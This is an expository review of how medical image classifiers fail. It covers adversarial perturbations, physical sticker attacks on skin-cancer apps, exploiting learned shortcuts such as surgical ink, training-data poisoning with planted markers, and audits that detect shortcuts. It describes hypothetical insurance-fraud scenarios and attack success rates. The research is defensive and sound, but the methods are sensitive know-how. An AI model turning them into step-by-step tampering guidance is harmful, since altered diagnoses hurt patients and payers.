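Taori and colleagues' method also gives a reason to doubt one of Moayeri and colleagues' conclusions. Moayeri and colleagues found that robust networks kept a smaller fraction of their accuracy on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in unusual settings, and concluded that the networks relied more on spurious features. But Taori and colleagues' trends are straight lines only after a transformation to log-odds, so the fraction that an ordinary network keeps can depend on its original accuracy. For example, if a shift divides every network's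 odds of a correct answer by six, a network with 76% accuracy falls to 35%, while one with 56% falls to 17%. The less accurate network keeps a smaller fraction without relying more on any shortcut. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, so the experiments that swapped only backgrounds are better evidence of reliance on spurious features.

Newer work has not settled the question. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training helped with bird recordings, and cites several studies that found benefits under other shifts, including changes in correlations. Differences in the norm, attack strength and kind of shift could explain why such studies disagree with Moayeri and colleagues. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), which did not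 study attacks, found that large pretrained models did well on controlled datasets but were often less effective on real-world ones. Models also handled spurious correlations less well than other shifts, even some combinations of shifts.

### What this could mean for medical images

None of these experiments measured both robustness to attack and performance at another hospital in the same medical networks. A medical paper with "adversarial training" in its title may not be about robustness to attack. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a method of that name in which a second network is trained to identify the hospital from the classifier's internal features, and the classifier learns features that make this difficult. If a classifier trained this way performed well at a new hospital, that would not show that it resists small perturbations.

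Zech and colleagues' five datasets would allow a more direct test, because they differ mainly in how strongly the hospital predicts pneumonia. A research group could train one network on each dataset with standard training, then attack all five on the same test images. If reliance on the hospital makes networks vulnerable, the one trained on the balanced dataset should be the hardest to attack. The test images would need equal rates of pneumonia at both hospitals, because otherwise a conspicuous hospital marker could make the networks that relied on it look more robust, as the tint did in CIFAR-10. The group could then repeat the experiment with adversarially trained networks and test all the networks on X-rays from Indiana, to see whether resistance to attack comes with better or worse performance at a new hospital.

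## How can someone deliberately exploit a medical image classifier's weaknesses?

An attacker can exploit a medical image classifier in two ways. One is to compute a small perturbation, which may work on any classifier. The other is to add a cue that the classifier already associates with a disease, such as surgical ink around a mole, which works only if the classifier relies on that cue. Researchers have mostly measured how often attacks succeed, not whether a shortcut made them possible, but their experiments are still relevant to that question because only the second method requires a shortcut.

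### Who would gain from an attack?

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) argues that medicine gives people unusually strong reasons to attack classifiers. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and the paper cites an estimate that fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers' payments often depend on the diagnosis, and some doctors and hospitals already "upcode", choosing the diagnostic codes that pay most. If insurers required a classifier to confirm a diagnosis before they paid, a dishonest doctor would have a reason to alter the image.

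Finlayson and colleagues describe several scenarios, all hypothetical:

- A dermatologist who earns money from each procedure alters pictures of harmless moles so that a classifier confirms the need for surgery.
- A company testing a cancer drug alters chest scans so that a classifier reports the result the company wants. A successful cancer drug had a median revenue of $1.67 billion four years after approval.
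- An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic retinopathy alters mildly positive images, so that fewer patients qualify.

The dermatologist and the drug company supply the images themselves, so they would not have to break into anything, but an outsider who wanted to sabotage a hospital would have to. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. This finding suggests that security is often poor, although being able to read an image on a server does not mean being able to change it before a classifier receives it.

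A fraudster could also submit another patient's image. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an insurer could detect this by comparing the image with the patient's earlier ones, because X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. A small perturbation to the patient's own image leaves those personal features intact. The fraudster could alter only borderline cases, where specialists disagree anyway, so a human reviewer would have little chance of noticing.

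What an attacker can do depends on what they can reach:

| What the attacker can change | Example | Who might have access |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's skin | Ink around a mole | Doctor or patient |
| The camera | A sticker on the lens | Clinic staff |
| The image file | A computed perturbation | Clinic staff, insurer or intruder |
| The training data | Marked or wrongly labelled images | Anyone who supplies images or labels |

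Forging a scan, for instance by adding or erasing a tumour, is a different problem, because the forged picture really does show something else.

### Has anyone done this?

Finlayson and colleagues mention one real fraud, by a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. The case shows that the motive exists, but the attack they describe on a classifier is hypothetical.

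When a follow-up article appeared in *Science*, their lead author, Finlayson (2019), wrote in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* that attacks on imaging systems were not very realistic at the time, because he could not find an insurer or regulator that used image classifiers to approve anything. He also thought people were unlikely to attack diagnostic systems to hurt patients, since pacemakers had been open to hacking for more than a decade and he saw few people motivated to hack them. Asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare, he answered "Nowhere close!" and listed distribution shift and confounders among the problems he thought of first. Insurers may have changed how they use image classifiers since then.

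The closest real behaviour Finlayson knew of involved billing claims rather than images. Insurers were already using machine learning to approve or refuse claims, and doctors and hospitals were trying combinations of codes until they found ones that insurers would pay for. Finlayson argues that this is already an adversarial attack, though a technically boring one, because the doctors and hospitals crafted the data to influence an algorithm.

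By that standard, a doctor who takes several photographs of a mole and submits the one most likely to get the desired answer is also an attacker. The doctor is exploiting the instability that Young and colleagues found between photographs of the same lesion, although the chosen photograph is not an adversarial example in the sense of an altered input. If a network misjudged a certain lesion in one photograph out of ten, and the errors were independent, five photographs would give the doctor a 41% chance of having at least one that the network misjudged.

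Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether a system's users have a motive to manipulate its output, and whether they could manipulate its input unnoticed. The risk is probably small if a classifier helps a doctor who has no stake in the answer, but it could be considerable if the classifier decides whether the doctor gets paid.

### Perturbing the image file

Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers to attack. The first detected diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, the second detected pneumothorax in chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, and the third detected melanoma in dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. Each was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the medical images.

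They used PGD to compute a separate, barely visible perturbation for each image, with an L∞ limit of 0.02 (about five brightness levels if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1). They also computed a conspicuous patch that was meant to work on any image and in any position. As a control, they made patches from unaltered medical images that the classifier had assigned to the target class with high confidence. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy:

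| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Control patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The control patch cut the AUC on chest X-rays from 0.937 to 0.539, and the AUC on skin images with the patch was 0.482. Both are close to guessing, so a crude patch was enough to ruin the classifiers' ranking of cases. Accuracy on the X-rays stayed high, probably because most of them were healthy, and a network that labels nearly every image healthy is then usually right. Computing the patch let the attacker make nearly every answer wrong.

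*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* compares five convolutional networks for skin cancer under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. All five were highly vulnerable after ordinary training, and adversarial training helped some more than others. One of the five was ConvNeXt, a fairly modern design that borrows ideas from transformers, so the problem extends beyond the older networks that Finlayson and colleagues attacked.

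#### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the white-box attacks on the same three tasks with perturbations of different sizes. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, or one brightness level, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal images and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin images. The paper reports that attacks on ordinary photographs often need perturbations larger than 8/255, and concludes that medical images are much easier to attack.

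This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two figures come from different kinds of attack. The figure for photographs comes from earlier work on targeted attacks, in which the attacker has to produce one chosen label, out of 1,000 for ImageNet. Ma and colleagues accepted any wrong label, which is usually much easier. Ordinary photographs can also lie very close to an error when any wrong label will do. Ford and colleagues found an error at an L2 distance of 0.024 from a photograph of a panda. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255 gives a perturbation about 60 times as long. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that the kind of attack accounts for some of the difference.

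Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray network also performed poorly on unaltered images, with an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.94 for Finlayson and colleagues' network on images from the same collection. If a network barely separates diseased from healthy patients, its failure under attack is weak evidence about how a good classifier would perform.

They propose two reasons for the vulnerability they found. Medical images often have rich textures, and in some of them the network was sensitive to changes over a large area, including parts unrelated to the diagnosis. The second reason, which they consider more important, is that a network designed to sort photographs into 1,000 classes is too complex for a medical task with two. In their plots, the loss rose much more steeply around medical images than around photographs. But they used a ResNet-50 for every task, so they did not test whether a smaller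 network would resist attacks better. The second reason is also hard to reconcile with the superposition account, which predicts that a network with spare capacity will be less vulnerable.

#### Are the attacks easy to detect?

Ma and colleagues also found that simple detectors could recognise the altered images. They attacked the images the network had classified correctly, recorded its internal features for the original and altered versions, and trained the detectors on these features to tell the two versions apart. A detector that directly used the features from one of the last layers had an AUC above 0.98 for all four attacks on all three kinds of image. A detector trained on one attack also recognised the others. On ordinary photographs, similar detectors often have an AUC below 0.80 for some attacks.

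They attribute this to the perturbations moving the network's attention from the lesion to regions unrelated to the diagnosis. This shift created internal features that ordinary medical images rarely produce.

One detector, which measures how neighbouring images are arranged in the network's feature space, did less well. Its AUC was 0.65 for a simple one-step attack on skin images and 0.78 for the same attack on chest X-rays. The skin test set was small, with 107 images before any alteration.

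A more serious limitation is that the attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks concentrated on the diseased part of the image would be harder to detect. Bortsova and colleagues warn that most countermeasures fail easily once the attacker knows about them.

Even a very accurate detector of altered images would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is altered, and the detector catches 99% of altered images and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. Only about one in a hundred flagged images would be an attack.

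### When the attacker does not have the classifier

Finlayson and colleagues gave their black-box attacker a substitute model with the same design and training images as the target. Bortsova and colleagues studied what happens when the two models differ. Their attacker tries to cause any wrong answer, can change only the input image, and cannot query the target. To keep the perturbation hard to see, they compared several sizes and limited it to about two and a half brightness levels.

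They tested retinal photographs, chest X-rays and patches of lymph node tissue, using two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. They split the patients in each collection into two halves and trained the target on one half. All the networks started from random weights. The table gives the target's average AUC over two attack methods and both designs.

| Attacker's substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
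|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same design, half as many images of other patients | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different design, half as many images of other patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

An attacker who knew neither the target classifier's design nor its training data still did damage, but much less. Even this attacker had images from the same collection as the target's. A substitute model trained at another hospital would probably be even less useful because the machines and labels would be different, although Bortsova and colleagues did not test this.

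In a control test, randomly shuffling each perturbation's pixels kept its size the same but lowered the AUC by at most 0.01 at this limit, so the arrangement of the changes caused the errors.

In their black-box tests, perturbations became visible before they were highly effective. This tempers Ma and colleagues' conclusion, since it suggests that medical systems may not be very easy to attack from outside.

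#### A shared starting point

Many medical networks are pretrained on ImageNet. Attacks on retinal images were much more effective when both the target and the attacker's substitute had been pretrained this way. When the two networks shared a design and medical training images, attacks lowered the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00 with pretraining and from 0.86 to 0.44 with random starting weights. For chest X-rays, the AUC fell to 0.31 with pretraining and 0.48 without it. Pretraining had the opposite effect on tissue images, where the AUC fell to 0.61 with it and 0.41 without it.

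This pattern matched how much pretraining improved ordinary accuracy, which was a lot for retinal images, less for chest X-rays and not at all for tissue. Bortsova and colleagues therefore suspect that networks that benefit from ImageNet pretraining keep more of what they learned from it, and so are more alike. If they are right, attacks transfer partly because the networks share features learned from everyday photographs. A medical network might use these features to recognise which hospital an image came from, but it did not first learn them from a correlation between hospital and disease.

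When developers have little data, pretraining can make a classifier more accurate but also more vulnerable to attack. With only a tenth of the training images, a pretrained retinal network had an AUC of 0.88, which an attack reduced to 0.13. A network trained from random weights only fell from 0.61 to 0.60, but it was barely useful even before the attack.

The same concern may apply to the foundation models that many pathology tools now depend on. If two companies build classifiers on the same public model, an attacker can download that model and needs to guess only the small part each company added. This is an inference from experiments with smaller networks, as Bortsova and colleagues did not attack foundation models.

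### One perturbation for every image

An attacker can save the effort of computing a separate perturbation for each patient by using a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes a classifier's answer on most images when added to them. This resembles acquisition shift, since a faulty detector would also leave the same trace on every image, but the attacker chooses the pattern to cause as many errors as possible.

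Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested universal perturbations on seven network designs. The networks sorted skin lesions into seven classes, cross-sectional scans of the retina into four, and chest X-rays into pneumonia or no pneumonia. The perturbation's L2 length was 4% of the average image's for skin and chest images and 6% for retinal scans. It changed the label Inception-v3 gave to 92.2% of skin images, 70.2% of retinal scans and 81.7% of chest X-rays. Random patterns of the same length changed the label for 14.1%, 1.0% and 2.4%, respectively.

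The abstract gives success rates above 80%, but the results for individual networks vary more than that suggests. On chest X-rays, the attack changed the answers of two older designs, VGG16 and VGG19, on only about 50% of images. That figure understates their vulnerability, because under attack each network gave almost every X-ray the same label, which made it useless for diagnosis. Half of the test patients had pneumonia, so that label was wrong about half the time.

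Hirano and colleagues could also choose the diagnosis. One perturbation, half as long as before, made Inception-v3 classify 96.1% of the chest X-rays as normal, and another of the same length made it classify 93.3% as pneumonia. Without an attack, it would have given each label to roughly half of them. Choosing the diagnosis would suit a fraudster better than causing random errors, since an insurer pays for particular diagnoses.

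The patterns seldom worked on networks of another design. Those computed for Inception-v3 changed such networks' answers on about 45% of skin images, but only 10% of chest X-rays and 2% of retinal scans. Patterns meant to produce a particular diagnosis had practically no effect on them. An attacker would therefore usually need the target network, or at least one of the same design.

Such an attacker may not need medical images, though. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, computed universal perturbations for the same kinds of medical network from 100,000 everyday photographs. These changed Inception-v3's answers on about 80% of skin images and 50% of chest X-rays, and made it call most of the X-rays normal. The perturbations still worked, though less well, against networks trained from random weights.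 Keeping patients' images private is therefore not enough to protect a network whose weights are public.

### Changing what the camera sees

The attacks described so far require access to the image file. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that a dishonest ophthalmologist might instead fix a patch to the camera lens, which would alter every picture as it is taken. A physical attack is harder because the pattern has to work despite changes in focus, lighting and position. It is still somewhat easier than a physical attack on a self-driving car, because clinics standardise how they take pictures.

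Kügler and colleagues studied physical attacks in dermoscopy. Oda and Takemoto (2025), in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, also attacked products available to the public. They trained several networks on a public collection of skin lesions and found patterns that fooled most of them. They then put transparent stickers with such patterns on the cameras of mobile devices and tested three skin cancer apps whose internal design they did not know.

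The attacks succeeded in 50% to 80% of attempts across the three apps, and the changes to the pictures were hard to see. In all three apps, pictures of melanomas were more vulnerable than pictures of harmless moles. Oda and Takemoto believe their experiment was the first to demonstrate such an attack on medical apps already in use. It does not show that anyone has used one to commit a crime.

Some of these successes could come from ordinary instability between photographs, so we should compare the success rates with how often the apps change their answers without an attack. In Young and colleagues' study, networks gave inconsistent answers on about 30% of the lesions that staff had photographed more than once, though these apps may be more or less stable. The greater vulnerability of melanomas is worrying either way, because a false reassurance could delay treatment.

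### Using the shortcut itself

A network can learn to use the ink that dermatologists draw around suspicious lesions as a shortcut. Winkler and colleagues tested this in 2019 by comparing images with and without the ink. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reports that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly clears. *OASIS* (2026), a paper on generating artificial skin artefacts, notes that Winkler and colleagues also linked scale bars at the edge of the image to false alarms.

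Marked and unmarked photographs of the same lesion might differ in other ways, such as lighting. *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* (Jin and Ghassemi, 2025) reduced this problem by using an image generator to insert one artefact at a time into an existing picture. Comparing the two versions shows how much the artefact itself affects the classifier. Across three public collections of skin images, classifiers were most sensitive to ink markings, rulers and patches.

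They also found that classifiers needed an image's coarse features, such as broad areas of colour, to predict melanoma, and that those trained on whole images did better than those trained on the lesion alone. The background therefore helped on these collections, perhaps partly through legitimate information about the surrounding skin and partly through artefacts.

These researchers showed that a visible cue can change the diagnosis, though none of them was trying to commit fraud and the ink in Winkler and colleagues' study was a normal part of clinical practice. The dishonest dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' scenario could therefore probably change a diagnosis by marking the skin with a pen instead of altering the image on a computer.

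#### Why this needs no gradient

Computing a perturbation usually requires gradients from the target or a similar network, but using the ink does not, because the classifier learned to respond to it during training. The attacker only has to know which cue goes with which diagnosis. They could learn this from a published study, from a public dataset, or by testing a few marks on the classifier.

In the two-cue model, someone can raise a healthy patient's predicted probability of disease from 3.6% to 75% by adding the site mark. The disease sign has a weight of 1.10 and the site mark a weight of 2.20. When both are absent, the log-odds are −1.10 − 2.20 = −3.30. Adding the mark raises them to −1.10 + 2.20 = 1.10, even though the patient's body and the disease sign have not changed.

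The cue can also be large, as long as the correct diagnosis stays the same. Ink on healthy skin qualifies, even though it changes many pixels by far more than eight levels. A human reader would see the ink but have no reason to suspect it, because genuine images contain ink too. For the same reason, a detector that looks for unusual internal features, like those of Ma and colleagues, might not flag it. This is also an inference, because none of these studies tested a detector on added ink.

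A shortcut gives the attacker less control than a computed perturbation. Ink makes the classifier more likely to answer melanoma, so it could help someone bill for needless surgery but not hide a cancer. To hide one, the attacker would need to add a cue associated with harmless lesions or remove a cue the classifier relies on. DeGrave and colleagues' token swaps shifted the scores of COVID-19 X-rays in both directions, though the positive image was still classified as positive. Drawing a chest drain on a healthy X-ray might also raise the score for pneumothorax, but networks differ in how much they rely on drains, so someone would have to test it on the network in question.

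Relying on shortcuts makes a classifier vulnerable to attacks like these almost by definition, since a classifier that ignores ink cannot be fooled by ink. The same classifier could still fail completely under PGD. Finlayson, Ma, Bortsova and Hirano, with their colleagues, all reported high success rates with computed perturbations, but they did not measure how much their networks relied on shortcuts. Their results therefore don't show whether that reliance makes classifiers vulnerable to small perturbations.

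### Planting a shortcut in the training data

An attacker who can influence the training data can create a new shortcut instead of looking for an existing one. In this form of data poisoning, they add training images that have a chosen mark and the label they want the mark to produce. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker adds the mark to a new image to get that label. Something similar happened by accident in the early COVID-19 collections, but here the attacker chooses the spurious correlate.

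A simple calculation shows why this can work with few images. Suppose a training set has 5,000 diseased and 5,000 healthy patients, and 50 of the healthy images carry a symbol that appears in no other image. To avoid dividing by zero, we add one imaginary image with the symbol to each class. The symbol is then 51 times as common among healthy patients, so a classifier that uses Bayes' rule gives it a weight of ln 51 = 3.93 towards health. In the two-cue model, the disease sign and the site mark together have a weight of 3.30 towards disease. If someone added the symbol to the image of a diseased patient with both cues, the log-odds of disease would be 3.30 − 3.93 = −0.63, and the classifier would classify the patient as healthy.

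Real networks do not count in this way, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments, networks learned strong planted patterns from even fewer images. The experiments did not use medical images, so we can only infer that a diagnostic network trained on a large, varied collection would learn a planted cue as readily.

Access may be the main obstacle to poisoning. An attacker would have to contribute images or labels to a dataset before a developer trained a classifier on it. Public collections seem the most exposed, because many teams reuse them and one poisoned collection could affect every classifier trained on it. Bortsova and colleagues recommend relying less on public data because an attacker can use the same data to train a substitute model. Using private data would also make poisoning harder for outsiders, but not for someone who works at the hospital.

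A planted shortcut is also harder to notice than a natural one. If the developers split the poisoned collection at random, about one test image in 200 carries the symbol, always with the label the classifier has learned to associate with it, so accuracy on the internal test stays the same or rises slightly. An external test would not reveal the shortcut either, because another hospital's images do not contain the symbol, and the classifier would perform normally on them until the attacker added it.

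## How can shortcuts be found before a classifier is deployed?

Like the planted symbol, some natural shortcuts can go undetected in both internal and external tests. External images are also scarce, and a team that keeps testing on the same ones gradually fits its classifier to them. Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration discourages such reuse. They argue that developers should first run less demanding checks to detect classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons.

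### Auditing the data

A network can learn a shortcut only if a cue predicts the label and the network can recognise that cue in the image. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, built an audit called G-AUDIT around these two conditions. It gives two scores to every attribute recorded with the images, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph:

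- Utility measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y. It is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They rescale it so that an attribute that determines the label scores 1.
- Detectability measures how well a network can recover A from the image. They train a network to predict A, then compute the mutual information between its predictions and the true values.

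The disease itself could inflate the detectability of a patient attribute. If melanoma is more common in older patients, for example, a network could partly guess a patient's age by recognising melanoma. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks on the diseased and the healthy images, so that the diagnosis can't help a network guess the attribute.

They audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignant or benign as the label:

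| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size can indicate which camera or clinic produced a photograph, even though it has nothing to do with cancer. Drenkow and colleagues had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, yet a network could still predict the original size. A developer who checked only for bias by age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three attributes with the highest utility.

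A utility of 0.05 is fairly low. If a marker is either present or absent and the two labels are equally common, a marker with this utility matches the label in about 63% of images. The site mark in the two-cue model matches the label in 90% of images and has a utility of 0.53.

To estimate how much harm a weak correlation could do, Drenkow and colleagues added a visible marker to the images and trained classifiers with different degrees of correlation between marker and label. They then tested each classifier on images where the marker always pointed to the wrong label. When the marker's correlation with the label in training matched that of the year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This estimate is pessimistic because the marker is perfectly detectable and a new hospital would rarely reverse a correlation completely. The test resembles the row of the two-cue table in which an attacker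 sets the mark, but a computed perturbation could do more damage.

*Data AUDIT* (2023) reports that an earlier version of the method reliably found almost imperceptible planted artefacts. But a real sign of disease would also score highly on both measures, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which attributes are spurious. Like Zhang and colleagues' shortcut detectives, the audit can show that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular classifier uses it.

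### Hiding parts of the image

If a classifier detects pancreatic cancer from the pancreas, it should fail when the pancreas is removed from the image. Mahmood and colleagues tested this on 82 CT scans of healthy pancreases from one public collection and 82 of diseased pancreases from another. The healthy scans came from Philips and Siemens machines and the diseased scans from General Electric machines, so a network could separate the two classes by recognising the manufacturer.

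Mahmood and colleagues trained networks to distinguish patients with cancer from those without, using four versions of the scans: the whole scan, the scan without the pancreas, the pancreas alone, and a "noise image". To make the noise image, they subtracted each slice from the next, which cancels most of the anatomy, and then removed the remaining anatomy. A network that can still distinguish the patients must be using traces of how the machines made the scans. They report that their system appeared to perform well in many of these settings but was relying on spurious correlations. Their internal test set had only 17 patients. They also tested the networks on 116 scans, half of them from patients with cancer. All 116 came from a single model of scanner, so recognising the manufacturer could not help.

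Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran a much larger test on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They trained networks on five versions of the images:

- the full X-ray;
- the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline;
- the X-ray with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out;
- only the lungs;
- only the rectangle around the lungs.

The rectangles are needed because the outline of a blacked-out lung still shows its shape, which disease can alter.

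Networks trained and tested on X-rays without the rectangle had an AUC of at least 0.74 for all five findings, with the lowest value for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the projection had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image must contain useful information beyond these three.

This result shows only that cues exist outside the lungs. To find out whether an ordinary classifier uses them, Sourget and colleagues took the network trained on full X-rays and tested it on the altered ones. For every finding, it did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. When the lungs were cut out along their outline and shown alone, its AUC was near or below chance for some findings, including pneumonia.

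The poor result on lungs alone doesn't show that the network normally ignores them, because a mostly black X-ray is unlike anything in the training data. Its success without the lungs is stronger evidence of a shortcut, though some signs of disease lie outside the mask. The heart is mostly outside the lungs, for example, and fluid around a lung may extend past the outline. This explanation is less plausible for pneumonia, which is an infection of the lung itself. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the mask, the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until they blacked out the entire image.

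They ran the same test on photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 on full images, 0.78 on the disc alone, 0.58 with the disc removed, and 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc removed. These results are roughly what we would expect from a classifier that uses the disc.

But the network could still be using a shortcut inside the disc region. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible region in the images of one class only. The AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0, so the network was evidently very sensitive to size.

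### Looking for patterns in the errors

Developers can also look for a group of patients on whom the classifier does unusually badly. A label such as "pneumothorax" may cover several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and the classifier may do badly on one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

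A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 over all the cases, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Pedersen and colleagues cite the last two figures.

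When the network predicted a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time for X-rays with a chest drain and 60% of the time for those without. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, since the others are already being treated.

The overall AUC hides this difference because 80% of the cases had a drain. If both groups are compared with the same healthy X-rays, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by their size. Even if the network had only guessed on the patients without drains, its overall AUC would have been

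0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.85

With the reported AUC of 0.77 in that group, the same formula gives 0.91 instead of the published 0.87, so the three published figures may not all be based on the same comparison images.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the important subtypes in advance, which takes a lot of work and misses any subtype they don't think of. A reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare group. A computer can group the images by the network's internal features and compare the clusters' error rates. On the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with more errors and 84% of those in the cluster with fewer errors. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method did not separate images with metal implants from the rest.

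Poor results on a group don't always indicate a shortcut. Another network detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, presumably because they are harder to see. A classifier may also do poorly on a group because the training data contain few examples of it. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) removed three quarters of the dolphins from a training set of everyday photographs. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on dolphins but by only 4 on marine mammals as a whole.

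The drains could have a similar explanation. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, so the cases without drains may be smaller and fainter. The groups might also differ in other ways. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* warns that a subset chosen by one property can be unexpectedly skewed in another, such as the scanner used. To isolate the effect of the drain, a researcher would have to edit drains into or out of X-rays, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the corner markers.

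Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial chest X-ray network on several groups, including patients with drains, in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* The network's AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did not do meaningfully worse in any group, unlike the tumour biomarker models in the Warwick study.

### Predicting the result at another hospital

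If a team has no external images, it may still be able to estimate how well a classifier would do on them. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose the following procedure:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and measure its internal AUC.
2. Randomly rearrange the pixels within every image, using a new arrangement each time the image comes up in training.
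3. Train a second network on these shuffled images and measure its AUC on shuffled test images from the same source.
4. Calculate the estimate:

estimated external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

Shuffling an image's pixels removes all shapes but keeps the number of pixels at each brightness. A doctor can't diagnose anything from a shuffled X-ray. If a network can, it must be using the overall distribution of brightness. Ong Ly and colleagues assume that this distribution mostly reflects the equipment and its settings, and that what a network learns from it will not work at another hospital. They subtract the shuffled network's advantage over chance (its AUC minus 0.5).

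They compared the estimates with real external tests. These are the results for X-rays and CT scans, with small discrepancies due to rounding:

| Training images | External images | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
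| CheXpert | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic CT scans, lung disease | Radiotherapy CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Across all their datasets, which also included heart recordings, lung sounds and medical notes, the internal AUC was on average 0.20 too high and the estimate 0.04 too low. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the second average. Ignoring direction, the estimate was off by about 0.05 on average. The worst estimate was for heart recordings, where the method predicted 0.52 and the network scored 0.70. The estimate was closer than the internal AUC in eight of the 11 comparisons, but the internal AUC was closer for the network trained on CheXpert alone.

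The table also makes it less certain how much accuracy networks usually lose. Ong Ly and colleagues' network scored 0.73 on CheXpert after training on MIMIC-CXR, but none of Rafferty and Rajan's seven networks scored above 0.582 on the same pair of collections.

To check their assumption, Ong Ly and colleagues tested the networks trained on shuffled images on shuffled images from the other sources. The average AUC was 0.52, so very little of what those networks had learned carried over. But some diseases change the brightness of an image, and the method wrongly counts this real sign of disease as bias. It also misses any cue that depends on shape or position, such as the patient's posture.

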